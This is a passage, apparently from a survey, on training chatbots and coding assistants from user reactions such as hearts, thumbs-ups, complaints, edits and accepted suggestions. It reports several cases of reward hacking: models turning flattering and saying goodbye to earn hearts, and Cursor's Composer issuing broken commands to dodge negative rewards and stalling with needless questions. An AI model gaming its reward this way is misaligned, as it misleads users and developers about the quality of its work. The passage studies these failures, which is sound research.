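Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would get a heart, treating every message without one as a negative example. This is like counting every unclicked link as a rejection, which Joachims avoided by comparing a clicked link only with the unclicked links above it. Even an excellent answer counts as a negative example if the user never uses reactions. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because people rarely give those a heart.

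In training, the team combined this reward with two others for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' comparisons. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
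| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

If one message in a thousand gets a heart, a 28% increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The side effects were much more widespread. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. It had learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one.

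Before this experiment, the reward model had looked very reliable because its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But nobody had trained those versions to earn hearts. A score that predicts hearts well for such chatbots can still be a poor training target, because training raises the score in whatever way is easiest.

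Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-ups. Users tended to give them to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, which favoured long answers over questions. They also gave thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The share of positive reactions varied by type of conversation, so a model could score well by recognising a type, such as romantic role-play, without evaluating the reply. A thumbs-up could also reflect satisfaction with earlier messages.

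The team had also seen over-optimisation in version 12. The reward model scored it above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in a live test the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Because of this failure and the biases in users' reactions, the team kept signals from those reactions out of reinforcement learning. It used thumbs-ups and the chance that a user would continue the conversation only to help choose good replies as training examples, while annotators' comparisons provided the main reward. Nie and colleagues report that this prevents over-optimisation, and they treat a win rate above 65% as a warning of it.

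### Complaints and second attempts

Dissatisfied users often say what is wrong. Jin and colleagues used a language model to classify messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of users' messages, the user tried a request again with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only about 1% of messages were praise.

They had a language model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, and trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. This gives a relative signal, but it is partly artificial because the user never saw the rewrite. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. When the model rewrote its answers without the complaints, the figure was 46.3%, so the complaints account for less than a third of the improvement. Filtering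 mattered more. Most of the gain disappeared without a reward model to remove poor rewrites.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) got mixed results from similar data. They used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers and trained smaller models to imitate them. On WildChat data, answers that took account of the user's complaint raised one model's score on short questions to 6.86 out of 10, compared with 6.38 for answers written from scratch. On a harder test, the score fell from 28.0 to 23.4. They suggest that requests in the harder test were already clear, so a model that had learned to guess unspoken wishes may have followed them less closely. GPT-4o-mini was also much better than the models users had complained about, so it may have had less to learn from complaints about their mistakes.

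Training on praise was also risky, because prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average and some users praised a model for complying with harmful requests.

The remedy in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is to split each user message into parts. If a user corrects a fact, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem, only the correction should change the model's default behaviour. A second component learns when an optional refinement like the analogy is suitable, and the system does not learn from the poem request.

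### Edits and accepted suggestions

When a user edits a chatbot's draft, the system gets a better version of the text. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) treat the edited text as preferred to the draft, but not necessarily perfect. The method extends work that Joachims, one of the team, did earlier with Shivaswamy on learning from small corrections. The language model writes several drafts and shows the user the one with the highest DPO score. That draft and the user's edited version then form a pair for further training.

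If an edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the draft and the best possible text, the average regret is at most the pairwise learner's average loss divided by α, so halving α doubles the bound. On three standard tasks, with models of up to 13 billion parameters, the method learned faster than conventional RLHF. In conventional RLHF the system supplies both options, so Tucker and colleagues, citing Yue's 2009 paper, describe it as dueling-bandit feedback. An editor, by contrast, can introduce something the model would not have tried.

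In 2012, Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a regret bound for learning from users' corrections, and Tucker and colleagues later extended it to language models. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) came after both but presents itself as the start of the theory of learning from edits.

The code editor Cursor learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

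$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together, these figures imply only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions.

Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that carries out longer coding tasks, on users' reactions. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages. But Composer also learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Training on Meta's hearts instead led to fewer questions, because the hearts rewarded the end of a conversation.

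| Work | Signal from users | Absolute or relative | Correction for who responds or what they saw | Link to click research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs | Absolute | None described | None mentioned |
| Han and colleagues | Hearts | Absolute | None | Cites recommender systems, not click research |
| Nie and colleagues | Thumbs-ups, continued conversations | Absolute | None for these signals | None in its survey of related work |
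| Jin and colleagues | Follow-up messages | Relative | None | None in its survey of related work |
| Liu and colleagues | Follow-up messages | Absolute, or a new answer to imitate | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Follow-up messages | Neither, the message serves as guidance | None | None in its survey of related work |
| Tucker and colleagues | Edits | Relative | None, but the theory allows for bad edits | Cites coactive learning and dueling bandits |
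| Jackson and colleagues | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Absolute | New data from each updated model | None mentioned |

### Search remedies in a chatbot

Training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can reward flattery, much as training a search engine on clicks can reward tempting snippets. A searcher who clicks on a snippet soon sees the page and may find it disappointing, but a chatbot user has already read the flattering answer when rating it and may never learn that it was wrong. A chatbot can also learn to write new flattery for every user, whereas a search engine can only promote snippets that already exist.

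Airbnb reduced the snippet problem by counting bookings instead of clicks. For a coding assistant, a similar signal is whether an edit stays in the program. For a general chatbot, the nearest equivalent may be whether people come back. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model from individual answers.

Paired tests and random ordering carry over well when the system can show two answers. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that shows programmers two pieces of code from different models, one above the other. The order is random, and neither appears until both are ready, so a model gains nothing from position or speed. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke, or ignores both and keeps typing. As in interleaving, the same person compares both options for the same task. The tool made over 4.5 million suggestions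 but collected only 11,604 votes. Reading two long answers takes more effort than choosing between two short pieces of code, so a chatbot can't ask for such comparisons all the time. A paired test also doesn't help if most people prefer the flattering answer.

Weighting by the chance of being seen is less necessary when the screen shows only one answer, but a user may still not read all of it. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 online workers' mouse movements and used their webcams to track where they looked. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The method resembles Cornell's eye-tracking study, but few ordinary users would want a chatbot to record their eye movements through a webcam.

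The logs also contain no reactions to answers that the chatbot didn't give. A developer can in principle reweight old answers by how much more or less likely the updated model is to write them. The developer knows these probabilities exactly, unlike a search engine's propensities, but the weights can become extreme. If an update makes each of 100 words 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely (1.05 to the power of 100). *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that weighting also makes estimates highly variable in recommender systems. Cursor avoids the problem by releasing an updated model and collecting new reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours per round.

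A harder problem is that the people who react are not typical. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the chatbot will get 8 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, and seem to satisfy only 29% of its users. Dividing each count by its response rate recovers the 800 and the 200, but the response rates can't be worked out from the ratings alone. The same 28 ratings could come from 400 satisfied users with a response rate of 2% and 600 dissatisfied ones with a rate of 3.3%.

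A search engine can measure position bias by swapping results, but no similar swap can measure the bias in who leaves a rating, because that decision depends on the quality of the answer. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with AI-graded answers. The uncorrected average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method reduced the error to 4 to 13 points, but it needed outside information about how often each kind of rating arrives. Without it, their statistical models were still wrong by 22 to 33 points. A company could estimate the response rates by asking a random sample of users for ratings, provided most of them answered, but this would interrupt people and bring back explicit feedback.
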